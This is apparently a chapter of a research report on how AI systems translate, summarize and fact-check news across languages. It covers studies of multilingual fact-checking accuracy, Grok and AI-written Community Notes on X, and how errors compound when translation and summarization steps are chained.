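The models answered Hindi questions in fluent Hindi but often retrieved English pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the model found an English shipping website that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. That answer may be closer to the truth, but a reader couldn't easily tell that it came from a different source. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, though it received only 3.1% of the citations.

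Part of the gap has other causes. The BBC's Hindi service publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the models did worse on those topics in every language. Suzgun and colleagues also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, where a search may favor English pages, so a reader in Delhi might get better results.

The scoring was also sometimes too strict. One article gave the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, so the usual official figure of 4,096 kilometers counted as wrong, even though it is only about 45 miles longer.

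Neither this audit nor the EBU's study included Swahili, Hausa or any other African language. Chatbots would probably do worse in many of these languages than in Hindi, because there are fewer news pages to find and the BBC's well-indexed sites are a favorable test. All these audits predate the models of autumn 2026, which may search better in Hindi too.

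## Automated fact-checking in more than one language

People also ask chatbots whether something they have read is true. Professional fact-checkers are increasingly adopting generative AI too, according to *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026). In both cases the software has to reach a verdict on a claim, and the evidence may exist only in a language the user can't read.

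### From a post to a verdict

Suppose someone posts in Hindi, "Porto has closed its maternity ward, and the minister doesn't care." The software first has to pick out a claim that evidence can settle. The closure is one, but whether the minister cares is mostly a matter of opinion. If the software translates the post, it also has to keep the tense. The ward is still open but may close, so translating "has closed" as "may close" can change the verdict from false to true, even if every later step goes well.

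The next step is to look for an earlier fact-check of the same claim, which can save hours of work. This is hard because a post and its fact-check may share almost no words. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in this kind of matching. In one example, a German post says that voting means accepting foreign administration under an "occupier statute", and the matching fact-check addresses the claim "Germany is an occupied country."

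A system succeeded on a post if a correct fact-check was among its ten best guesses. One entry, *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), succeeded 92% of the time when the post and the fact-check were in the same language and 85% of the time across languages. The drop is small, but the contest included only posts that had a matching fact-check, and most of the cross-language pairs involved English. All 2,337 test pairs with a Hindi post had an English fact-check, so the contest did not test matching Hindi posts with Portuguese fact-checks, for example. The supply of fact-checks is also uneven across languages. The test collection had 145,287 fact-checked claims in English and 583 in Thai.

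Translation helps match claims to existing fact-checks. Another entry, *QUST_NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), got better cross-language results from translated text than from the original text or both together. In *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims*, Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues (2025) worked with 47 languages and got their best results when a language model reordered the candidate matches.

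If nobody has checked the claim before, the software has to find evidence. A Hindi search may turn up nothing about a ward in Porto. *UrduFactCheck* (2025) describes a system that searches in Urdu first and, if it finds too little, translates the query and searches in English. That works for events that English-language media cover, but the best evidence on the ward is probably a ministry announcement in Portuguese. The system in *PASS-FC* (2025) can add up to two search languages, chosen partly by the place the claim is about, so it would probably add Portuguese here.

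A model then compares the claim with the evidence and chooses a label, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The third label matters most when the search was in the wrong language, because finding no report of a closure doesn't show that the ward is open.

Finally, the software explains its verdict. A Hindi reader who gets a link to a Portuguese announcement has to trust the explanation or have the announcement translated too.

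### When most "false" verdicts are wrong

How far to trust a verdict also depends on what share of the claims are false. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false, and its software is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims. The software would correctly label 45 claims as false, but it would also label 95 true claims as false.

| | Software says "false" | Software says "true" | Total |
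|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 "false" verdicts, 95 are wrong, or about two thirds. If p is the share of claims that are false and a is the software's accuracy, then:

Share of "false" verdicts that are wrong = (1 − p)(1 − a) ÷ [(1 − p)(1 − a) + p × a]

Suppose a checker is equally accurate on true and false claims, and 5% of the claims it checks are false. If its accuracy drops to 80% in another language, 83% of its "false" verdicts are wrong. If half of the claims are false, a checker with 90% accuracy gets only 10% of its "false" verdicts wrong. The same software can therefore be useful for checking posts that people already doubt but harmful for labeling everything a newspaper publishes.

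### Accuracy by language and model size

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that 174 fact-checking organizations had already assessed. Some of the claims were newer than the models' training data. The smaller models were less accurate than the larger ones but more confident. These gaps were widest for claims that were not in English or came from the Global South. Organizations with little money usually run small models, so they are likely to get more wrong verdicts and fewer warnings that a verdict is doubtful.

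*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) compares languages more cleanly by testing eight models on the same 1,500 claims, half of them true, in eight languages. The models were given no evidence, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. The score is the chance that a model rates a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. All eight models scored higher in English than in the other languages, by 0.046 on average but by 0.116 and 0.130 for the two smallest. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English but did little better than guessing in Arabic, at 0.523.

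Llama-3B seems to have had much of the information it needed to check the Arabic claims. When Ahmad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model as it processed those claims, the classifier scored 0.871. They then shifted and rotated those numbers to line up with the English ones, without retraining the model, and the model's own score in Arabic rose to 0.841. Across all the models, this adjustment closed 75% of the gap with English. Anyone who runs an open model could try the method, but a newsroom that uses a commercial chatbot has no access to its internal numbers.

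Fact-checkers usually do have evidence, and its language matters too. Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, took claims that came with written evidence and images and translated the texts into eight languages. They then tested every combination of claim language and evidence language, 81 in all. These are some of the results for Qwen3-VL 4B, a small model that had to choose among three labels:

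| Language of the claim | English evidence | Spanish evidence | Welsh evidence | Tigrinya evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.0% | 53.6% | 43.2% | 37.0% |
| Spanish | 54.6% | 54.0% | 42.5% | 35.5% |
| Welsh | 46.4% | 44.5% | 42.5% | 33.3% |
| Tigrinya | 40.1% | 39.7% | 34.3% | 35.0% |

Accuracy fell by 18 points when only the evidence was in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and by 15 when only the claim was. Trieu and colleagues mainly blame the language of the evidence, but the language of the claim lowered accuracy almost as much. The model judged Welsh and Tigrinya claims better with English evidence than with evidence in the claim's own language, so foreign evidence is not a handicap in itself. The difficulty is evidence that exists only in a language the model reads badly, such as a local report in Tigrinya about a local event.

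The exact losses are uncertain because Google's translation software produced all the non-English texts, and poor Tigrinya translations would lower the scores of even a model that processed Tigrinya well. The model tested was also weak in English. Trieu and colleagues note that large commercial models perform better with mixed languages.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small models evidence from published fact-checks on 190 claims per language. Another model had first removed the sentences that revealed the verdict.

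| Model | English | German | Greek | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0% | 70.5% | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 63.7% | 46.8% | 34.2% |

Translating the claims into English raised Llama's accuracy to 64.2% for Greek and 50.5% for Romanian. This simple step produced a large gain but did not close the gap with English. The test contained no true claims, though, and 181 of the 190 English ones were false, so a program that called everything false would have scored at least 95% in English. The low Romanian score may partly reflect answers of "not enough evidence", which counted as wrong when the claim was false. The claims also differed between languages.

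In Shah's tests, Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80% to 22% when software changed details in 40% of the most relevant sentences of evidence. A mistranslation of the key sentence could mislead a checker in the same way. The explanations were also worse in smaller languages. Two AI judges gave them an average of 19.0 out of 25 in English and 13.5 in Romanian.

A small specialized model can outperform larger general ones. In *When Scale Meets Diversity* (2025), a specialized model with 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 57.7% on multilingual claims, on a measure that gives rare and common verdicts equal weight. The best of several general models with 7 to 12 billion parameters scored 16.9%. Leading models also often disagree with each other. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by Lenz, which runs a fact-checking service, reports that five of them failed to agree on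 63% of about 1,000 user-submitted claims. Verdicts were given on a five-point scale, so some of these disagreements may be minor, and the 63% is not a rate of serious errors.

### What verdicts do to readers

In the first well-known experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed Americans political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

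The model's handling of true headlines helps explain this. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzed the data, the experiment used ChatGPT 3.5 and had 2,159 participants and 40 headlines, half of them true. The model confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, called 4 false, and gave uncertain answers on 13, so someone who followed its advice would have learned to distrust the news in general.

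Newer chatbots confirm true headlines far more often. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss each headline with a chatbot and rate it again. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 with web search, one using left-leaning sources and the other right-leaning ones. The chatbots judged 80% to 91% of the headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headline was true.

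When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust rose by 0.93 points in the first study and 1.09 in the second. When it correctly rejected a false one, trust fell by 0.78 and 0.85 points. The chatbot's politics made little difference. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points, about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly confirmed one. Wrongly confirming a false headline raised trust by less, 0.45 and 0.27 points.

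These conditions favored the chatbots, because the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the chatbots had instructions to cite such sites where possible, so they could often look up the answer. People also rated the same headline twice, and no comparison group did this without a chatbot. Some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. Still, the contrast with the 2024 experiment suggests that people will follow an AI verdict, and that whether this helps them depends on its accuracy. Both experiments took place in the United States, so they can't show how readers respond to weaker verdicts in Hindi or Swahili.

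### Grok and Community Notes on X

On the social network X, users can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's chatbot, typically answers within about a minute. Perplexity has a similar account. *@Grok Is This True?* counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to the two accounts between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

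A later version of that research, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), used 188 posts and found almost no gap. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. By this measure, Grok is about as good as one more fact-checker. But because the fact-checkers disagreed so often, their ratings can't show precisely how often Grok is wrong.

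In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, with effects comparable to those of professional fact-checks. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines.

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Among the posts it answered questions about, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. If these verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts people question are false, so "false" verdicts are much more trustworthy here than in the example with 5%. In a sample, Perplexity's model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding claims it couldn't settle. Only 30% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, and most of the others referred vaguely to "reports"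 or searches, so readers often can't check the verdicts themselves.

X also has Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write. Other volunteers rate them, and a note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Notes are rarer and slower than Grok's replies. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had a visible note, and half of those notes appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. X never displays notes that confirm a post is true.

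AI has written some of the Community Notes on X since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own AI writer produced 41% of the proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those shown to the public. It is instructed to write in the language of the post. Human raters still decide which notes appear. The number of new notes shown each day, whether by people or AI, rose by 86% in about a year. Of the posts with a visible note, 42% had only AI-written notes, and many of those posts might have had no note without the AI.

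Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, but an outside test also favors the AI. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Among politically moderate raters, the AI notes scored about 10 percentage points higher. A smaller share of the AI notes reached the public (13%, compared with 18% of human notes), but they usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings.

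Both studies measure whether people found the notes helpful, not whether the notes were accurate. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of the COVID-19 and vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate, but that was before AI writers joined. The helpfulness ratings don't show how accurate the AI notes are in Hindi or Arabic.

### New events and claims about AI

In October 2025 the American broadcaster MSNBC posted a video of a large "No Kings" protest that had just taken place in Boston. An AI note writer proposed a note wrongly saying that the video was from 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the note never won approval, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them. Raters also blocked two other AI-written notes, one saying that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021 and one calling the sitting president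 a "private citizen".

A model can reject a true report in this way when its search finds nothing newer than its training text, or when it gives that text more weight than the search results. No raters can block a chatbot's direct reply. In 2026 the British fact-checking organization Full Fact asked Grok about a false story that the British prime minister had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Grok rightly rejected the story but credited Mamdani with a statement he hadn't made. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected that error but then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

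Full Fact found 39 major errors by Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in five months. It doesn't say how many answers it checked, so the figure isn't an error rate. Language or unfamiliar surroundings may have contributed to some errors. Grok and a Gemini model misidentified a Bengali-language campaign video as an election victory celebration, and Grok misidentified a Gujarati community event in Blackburn as a council meeting. Google replied that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that its website had since consistently debunked the same claims.

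Chatbots can also confirm false claims about new events. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, six of 11 chatbots repeated a false claim that flight data showed China sending military aid to Iran, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Early in a story, a search may find little besides the rumor. Fact-checks published later often help. In Full Fact's test, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair window changed its answer after the fact-check appeared.

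News about AI is especially exposed to these problems because it is full of new names and results. A model trained before GPT-5.1 came out has no mention of that name in its training data and could label a true report about it a hoax. Web search should prevent this, but it may find nothing when a reader asks in a language with little technology news. The documented cases are about politics, so applying them to AI news is an inference. Some evidence also points against a strong tendency to reject AI news. Excluding mixed verdicts and refusals, Grok judged 55.5% of the questioned posts about technology and AI to be true, slightly more than the 51.4% for all topics.

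AI-generated images may be harder for AI to fact-check than news about AI. Many of the 39 errors Full Fact found involved a chatbot accepting a fake picture or video as real, including an AI-generated view of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission. Li and Bakker's AI writer had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content, although it did clearly better on posts about health.

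## What happens when the steps are chained

Researchers usually test translation, summarizing and question answering separately, but one story can go through all three. Software might translate the Porto report into English, a publisher's tool might summarize the translation, and a chatbot might use the summary to answer a question in Hindi.

### How losses multiply

Suppose each step damages a share d of the facts it should pass on, by altering or dropping them. If the damage at each step is independent of the damage at the others, a fact's chance of getting through n steps intact is:

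Survival = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

If translation damages 3% of the facts, summarizing 5% and answering 5%, about 87.5% survive all three steps (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.875). A story with 20 key facts would then have only a 7% chance of keeping them all (0.875²⁰). The least accurate step has the largest effect. If the translation is from a low-resource language and damages 20% of the facts, survival falls to 72%.

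The formula counts a lost first name the same as a lost "not". It also assumes that every fact is equally likely to be damaged, which makes long chains look worse than they are. Suppose half of the facts are so simple that they always survive, and the other half have a 10% chance of damage at every step. The average chance of damage in the first step is 5%, so the formula predicts that 60% of the facts will survive ten steps. In fact, 67% would survive, because many of the fragile facts are lost early and most of the remaining ones are safe.

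*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports a similar result for 19 models that edited documents from 52 fields, such as accounts and recipes. The models made a change and then reversed it, for example by splitting a ledger into separate files and merging them again. After one such pair of edits, GPT-5.4's documents scored 94.3 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. After ten pairs they scored 71.5, which is higher than the 56 they would have scored if every pair had lowered the score by the same proportion as the first.

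About 80% of the damage came from occasional pairs of edits that each lowered a document's score by at least 10 points, so a few good results are weak evidence that a chain is reliable. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after one pair of edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after ten. These edits were harder than most newsroom tasks, so the scores themselves don't apply to news.

### Why the steps are not independent

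A later step can repair an earlier error or hide it. Suppose the English translation wrongly says that the Porto ward will close before March, but also says that women who have booked can still give birth there. The model writing the summary may correct the error, because the rest of the article makes the closure unlikely. But it may instead leave out the sentence about bookings, and then readers of the summary will see no sign of the mistake.

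*Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI editing. An editing model changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent", which would be false if the true value were 1.49. The change is easy to spot next to the original, but if the model also rewrites the rest of the passage to match, the false precision looks like part of the argument.

A later step can also hide an earlier error by rewording it fluently. If a summary turned the "ethnic harvesting challenge" in Facebook's translation from Welsh into "a multicultural farming contest", readers would lose the odd wording that warned them of the mistake.

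Translation may hide errors less often than summarizing does. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) passed texts through four languages and back into English. They report that models told to translate faithfully tend to reproduce awkward phrasing instead of smoothing it out. Part of their evidence is only indirect, namely that models ranked in nearly the same order on 60 especially tricky sentences as on the main test. A summarizing model has to rewrite the text, so it has more chances to smooth over a mistake.

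When one model performs two steps, it can make the same mistake in both. Suppose a model confuses the Hausa words for "strike" and "meeting". If it translates an English story about a strike into Hausa and back, the two errors cancel out and the English looks correct, but a Hausa reader would read about a meeting instead. Tests that translate a text back into English can miss such errors.

The steps in human news chains aren't independent either. *Same Change, Different Meaning* cites a 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues, which examined press releases and news stories about health research that had found only correlations. When the university's press release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. If journalists had introduced the exaggeration independently of the release, the two figures would be about equal. A gap this large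 suggests that many reporters repeated what the release said, though some findings may also be easier for anyone to exaggerate.

### Three routes to a short foreign story

A publisher that wants a short Korean version of a long English article can translate the article and then summarize the translation, summarize it in English and then translate the summary, or ask a model for a Korean summary in one step.

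Translating first lets the model use the whole article as context and gives an editor a full Korean text to check the summary against. Summarizing first lets the model summarize in English, the language models handle best, and leaves less to translate. But the summary may omit a detail needed for the translation, such as the judge's gender. Producing the Korean summary in one step leaves no intermediate text to check.

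Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, compared these routes on 200 English news articles and 24 target languages. An AI judge scored how well each summary agreed with its source, with 5 as the best score:

| Model | Target languages | Translate, then summarize | Summarize, then translate | One step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | High-resource | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.65 |
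| Qwen3.5 2B | Low-resource | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| Tiny Aya | High-resource | 4.14 | 4.09 | 4.25 |
| Tiny Aya | Low-resource | 2.02 | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | High-resource | 4.51 | 4.50 | 4.57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Low-resource | 4.01 | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | High-resource | 3.89 | 4.32 | 4.33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low-resource | 3.24 | 3.50 | 3.28 |

No route was always best, and the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of route. For Qwen3.5 9B, the three routes scored within 0.07 points of each other. Translating first was risky for some models, probably because errors in a full-length translation carried over into the summary. All three routes did worse than summarizing the same articles in English.

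These articles were all in English, so the results may not apply to news translated into English. For a Swahili report with English readers, translating first could work better because the AI would then summarize English text.

*Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) describes a way to summarize articles through English for readers of the original language. A model translates the article into English, summarizes it in two sentences and translates the summary back. This adds two translations, so it helps only if summarizing in English saves more facts than the translations lose. If summarizing damages 20% of the facts in the original language and 5% in English, then by the survival formula, more facts survive the route through English as long as each translation damages less than about 8% of them.

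Chaining the steps can also change how certain a story sounds. One article in Ryu and colleagues' test was about a man who denied an accusation that he had manipulated a Wikipedia biography. The one-step Korean summary said suspicions had been raised. Summarizing before translating gave "officially accused" instead. Translating first led to a summary that presented the manipulation as fact, saying sanctions had been imposed because of it, though the summary still included his denial.

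Errors also differed between languages. An English article mentioned a Scottish Cup semifinal between Hibs and Falkirk. The German summary got this right, but the Hungarian one called it the final and the Turkish one placed it in the "Champions Cup". Checking only the German summary would have missed both errors.

When a model produces a summary in another language in one step, it seems to translate and summarize at about the same time rather than in sequence. Ryu and colleagues examined the models' internal calculations and found that words in the target language and words from the expected summary became probable at about the same late stage. Made-up names and numbers also emerged at that stage. The error rate for the one-step method therefore has to be measured directly, not calculated from separate rates for translation and summarizing.

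### What human judges made of cross-language summaries

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, had people rate summaries in 12 languages. The source texts were sets of restaurant and product reviews, often in several languages at once. The best models for faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 7, were Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.03), GPT-4.1 (5.98) and Claude 4 (5.95). Mistral 7B, the weakest, got 3.66.

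Japanese was the hardest language, although it has plenty of training text. Only the three leading models averaged above 5 in Egyptian Arabic. Summaries often sounded unnatural because the models used the wrong dialect or left quotations untranslated.

The raters knew English and the language of the summary but not necessarily the languages of the reviews, so they relied on English translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that model and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same mistake with a review, Pro's summary would have looked faithful. This may have slightly favored Gemini.

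Kocmi and colleagues also tested AI judges on these summaries. The best judges ranked two systems the same way people did about 91% of the time, but their comparisons of two individual summaries matched people's only about half the time, counting ties. The small differences between routes in Ryu and colleagues' results are therefore uncertain, while a gap as large as Tiny Aya's 2.02 against 3.20 is probably real.

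### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 150 BBC news articles, 150 book summaries and 150 film scripts, and the other language was French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai. After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked what share of the statements in the new version was supported by the original.

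One article was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the article described a bus that had been fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, it described a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion. The number 50,000 remained in every round, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment, so a check that only looked for the original numbers would have missed these errors.

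On the news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy about 4.5 times as fast when translating through Thai as through French, and Mistral 7B about 5.4 times as fast. When the program picked one of the two models at random for each translation, the Thai chain did better than with Mistral alone but worse than with Llama alone, because a good model can't restore a fact that a weaker one has already removed.

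Chains with several languages were less accurate. When each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German, only 5.4% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds, or 50 translations. Most of the loss happened in those first ten rounds, and by round 100 the share had fallen to 4%.

Accuracy fell more slowly when the model chose words less randomly. On 30 news articles translated through French, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady when the model almost always picked the most probable token, but it kept falling at the highest randomness setting. Telling the model not to add, omit or change any detail also helped.

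But a text can stop changing and still misstate the original. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences repeatedly. When the models always picked the most probable token, the sentence usually settled into one wording or a short cycle. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". If an early round introduces an error, later rounds can repeat it indefinitely.

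This may help explain why always picking the most probable token preserved facts here but made claims sound more certain in the tests by Belem and colleagues. A model could drop "may" in the first round and keep everything else the same in later rounds.

Belem and colleagues also repeated their paraphrasing for five rounds. Most changes in certainty came in the first round for sentences from scientific papers, but they continued to build up for those from radiology reports. The small version of Claude 4.5 made 20% of the sentences sound more certain after one round and 40% after five. If each sentence had an independent 20% chance of changing this way in every round, the figure after five would have been 67%.

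Mohamed and colleagues used small models that are now old. Skorobogat and colleagues' test of 200 texts, mostly short passages and abstracts, gives a better idea of how newer models perform. A text passed if it scored at least 80 out of 100 after being translated through four languages and back into English. With Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, 97% of texts passed on routes through widely used languages, such as Romanian, Hungarian, German and Polish. The pass rate fell to 78.5% through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and to 40% through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The next-best model averaged only 32% on these two harder routes.

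### How far this resembles real news

The early rounds of these experiments are the most relevant, because a real story rarely goes through 100 automatic steps and an editor may correct it along the way. Real chains also combine different tasks, so a translation that keeps every fact can still lose most of them when a phone shortens it to one line.

The biggest difference is that a later outlet can often go back to the original, while each round in most of these experiments had only the previous output. If the chatbot answering the question in Hindi reads the Portuguese article instead of the English summary, it avoids the losses from the first two steps. Even if it damages 8% of the facts instead of 5% because Portuguese is harder for it, 92% survive instead of 87.5%. It also gets any corrections the publisher has made since.

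*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) imitated real news circulation more closely by continuing to supply outside reports. In each of five rounds, models wrote short articles from a set of sources, most of which contained a particular false claim. From the third round, some writers also received the models' earlier articles, while others received more outside reports instead. In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles by writers given the earlier articles, and in 85 of 96 by those given more outside reports.

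However, fewer of the articles presented the claim as true (14, compared with 22). They tended to attribute it to other people instead. One wrongly placed a NASA briefing in Houston with the words "Most community posts place the event in Houston". Such a sentence may report the sources accurately and still help spread the error.

These results are only suggestive. Liu chose sources that were mostly wrong, so the high totals don't measure how common false claims are in real news. One model, Kimi K2.6, also accounted for six of the seven additional articles with the false claim. But a further test suggests that errors are hard to correct. When Liu removed the false detail from earlier articles, new articles generally repeated it about as often as before, because the outside reports still contained it.

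Checking the original also requires a person or software that can read it well. Many newsrooms can't check an interview in Kikuyu, so they are more likely to rely on the first English version. If five outlets copy a wrong number from that version, a reader won't catch the error by comparing them.

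## Reporting on AI after translation and summary

AI systems are more likely to make errors when they translate and summarize a report about AI than one about a hospital. Researchers invent terms faster than other languages settle on translations for them, and they also give everyday words special meanings. For example, the numbers inside a model are called its "weights". Chinese has a separate word for these, "quanzhong", so a system that uses "zhongliang", the word for physical weight, mistranslates the term.

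Most findings about AI also hold only under particular conditions. For example, "Grok 4 answers 95% of news questions correctly" leaves out that the questions were multiple-choice. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, models in that test did much worse.

### Rare words in ancient Greek

Some of the best evidence on technical terms comes from translations of Galen, a Greek physician who died around the year 216. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 20 paragraphs into English. Ten came from a work of medical theory with two recent English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Specialists scored the translations with MQM without knowing which model had produced each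 one, and gave each critical error a weight of 25.

The 30 translations of the theory averaged 95.2 out of 100 and contained 5 critical errors in total. Translations of the recipes averaged 79.9 and contained 57. Most of the recipe paragraphs were translated nearly as well as the theory, but two that named many minerals and plants were translated very badly. GPT-5 made 13 critical errors in one of them and scored zero.

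Zainaldin and colleagues then measured the share of words in each paragraph that were rare, meaning that they appeared fewer than 50 times in a 10-million-word collection of mostly literary Greek. The share was 41% and 43% in the two worst paragraphs and no more than 24% in any other. Across the ten recipe paragraphs, the correlation between rare words and quality was −0.97. Without the two worst paragraphs it weakens to −0.71, which chance could just about explain in a sample of only eight. The models may also have seen the published translations of the theory during training, which would have raised their scores on it.

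Some of the rare words puzzle specialists too, because nobody is sure which mineral Galen meant. But the models also failed on words that specialists find easy, such as a Greek name for sage. The translation that the specialists scored at zero got about 73 on COMET, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality. That is only slightly below the average of about 77 for the recipe paragraphs that the models translated well.

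Zainaldin and colleagues expect the same failures in any field whose terms are rare in general text. They tested only Greek, but the prediction is plausible for AI news in a language with little writing about technology. They also recommend counting rare words as an easy way to find the passages that need an expert. For AI news, this would flag a newly coined term but miss "weights" and "safety", because these are common words that have specialized meanings in AI.

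### Test questions that change in translation

Much AI news consists of test scores, which translation can distort before journalists report them. Developers often test models in other languages with machine-translated questions. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined several well-known tests that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages.

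In a Slovene math problem, feet and cubic feet had become meters and cubic meters, which made the calculation wrong (a cubic meter is about 35 cubic feet). A Danish question asked about a shorter stopping time instead of a shorter stopping distance. In French, the moral judgment "wrong" had become "faux", which means factually incorrect. DeepL didn't introduce every error. One English question said "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeated the mistake.

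Eight models answered the questions in English and in translation. When a translation contained an error, the models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly, after adjusting for whether they had answered the English version correctly. GPT-5.2 flagged at least one error in 63% of the translated questions in the analysis, so the average loss across all of them was about 4 points. The link between errors and wrong answers is a correlation, and some questions may be hard both to translate and to answer.

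If a journalist reports that a model "loses six points in Slovene", part of that loss may therefore come from DeepL's translation errors. It is safer to report that one model beats another in Slovene, because Thellmann and colleagues estimated that the models' ranking would hardly change without those errors.

Tests in smaller languages can be much worse. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found only 20% of the items acceptable in a machine-translated Icelandic version of ARC, a set of science questions. The faults included both language errors and factual errors. An Icelandic newspaper may report a model's score on this test correctly and still tell readers little about how well the model handles Icelandic.

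### One word for safety and security

English-language writers on AI usually distinguish safety from security. Safety is about the harm an AI system might do through accidents or misuse. Security is about protecting the system from attackers, such as those trying to steal its weights. German "Sicherheit", Spanish "seguridad" and Chinese "anquan" can each mean either.

An article might say, "The safety team objected, but the security team approved the release." A word-for-word German translation uses "das Sicherheitsteam" for both, so the same team seems to object and approve. A careful translator can write "IT-Sicherheit" for security, or "ciberseguridad" in Spanish and "wangluo anquan" (network security) in Chinese, but headlines rarely have room for this.

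Translation into English has the opposite problem, because the software must choose between English words. *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* (2026), by Sommerhalder for the Swiss news site Watson, reports that ChatGPT readily produced fake articles in the name of real Swiss media. "Sicherheitslücken" usually means security vulnerabilities, so an obvious English translation of the headline is "Major security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT". English readers would expect a story about hackers, but the article is about ChatGPT doing what users asked.

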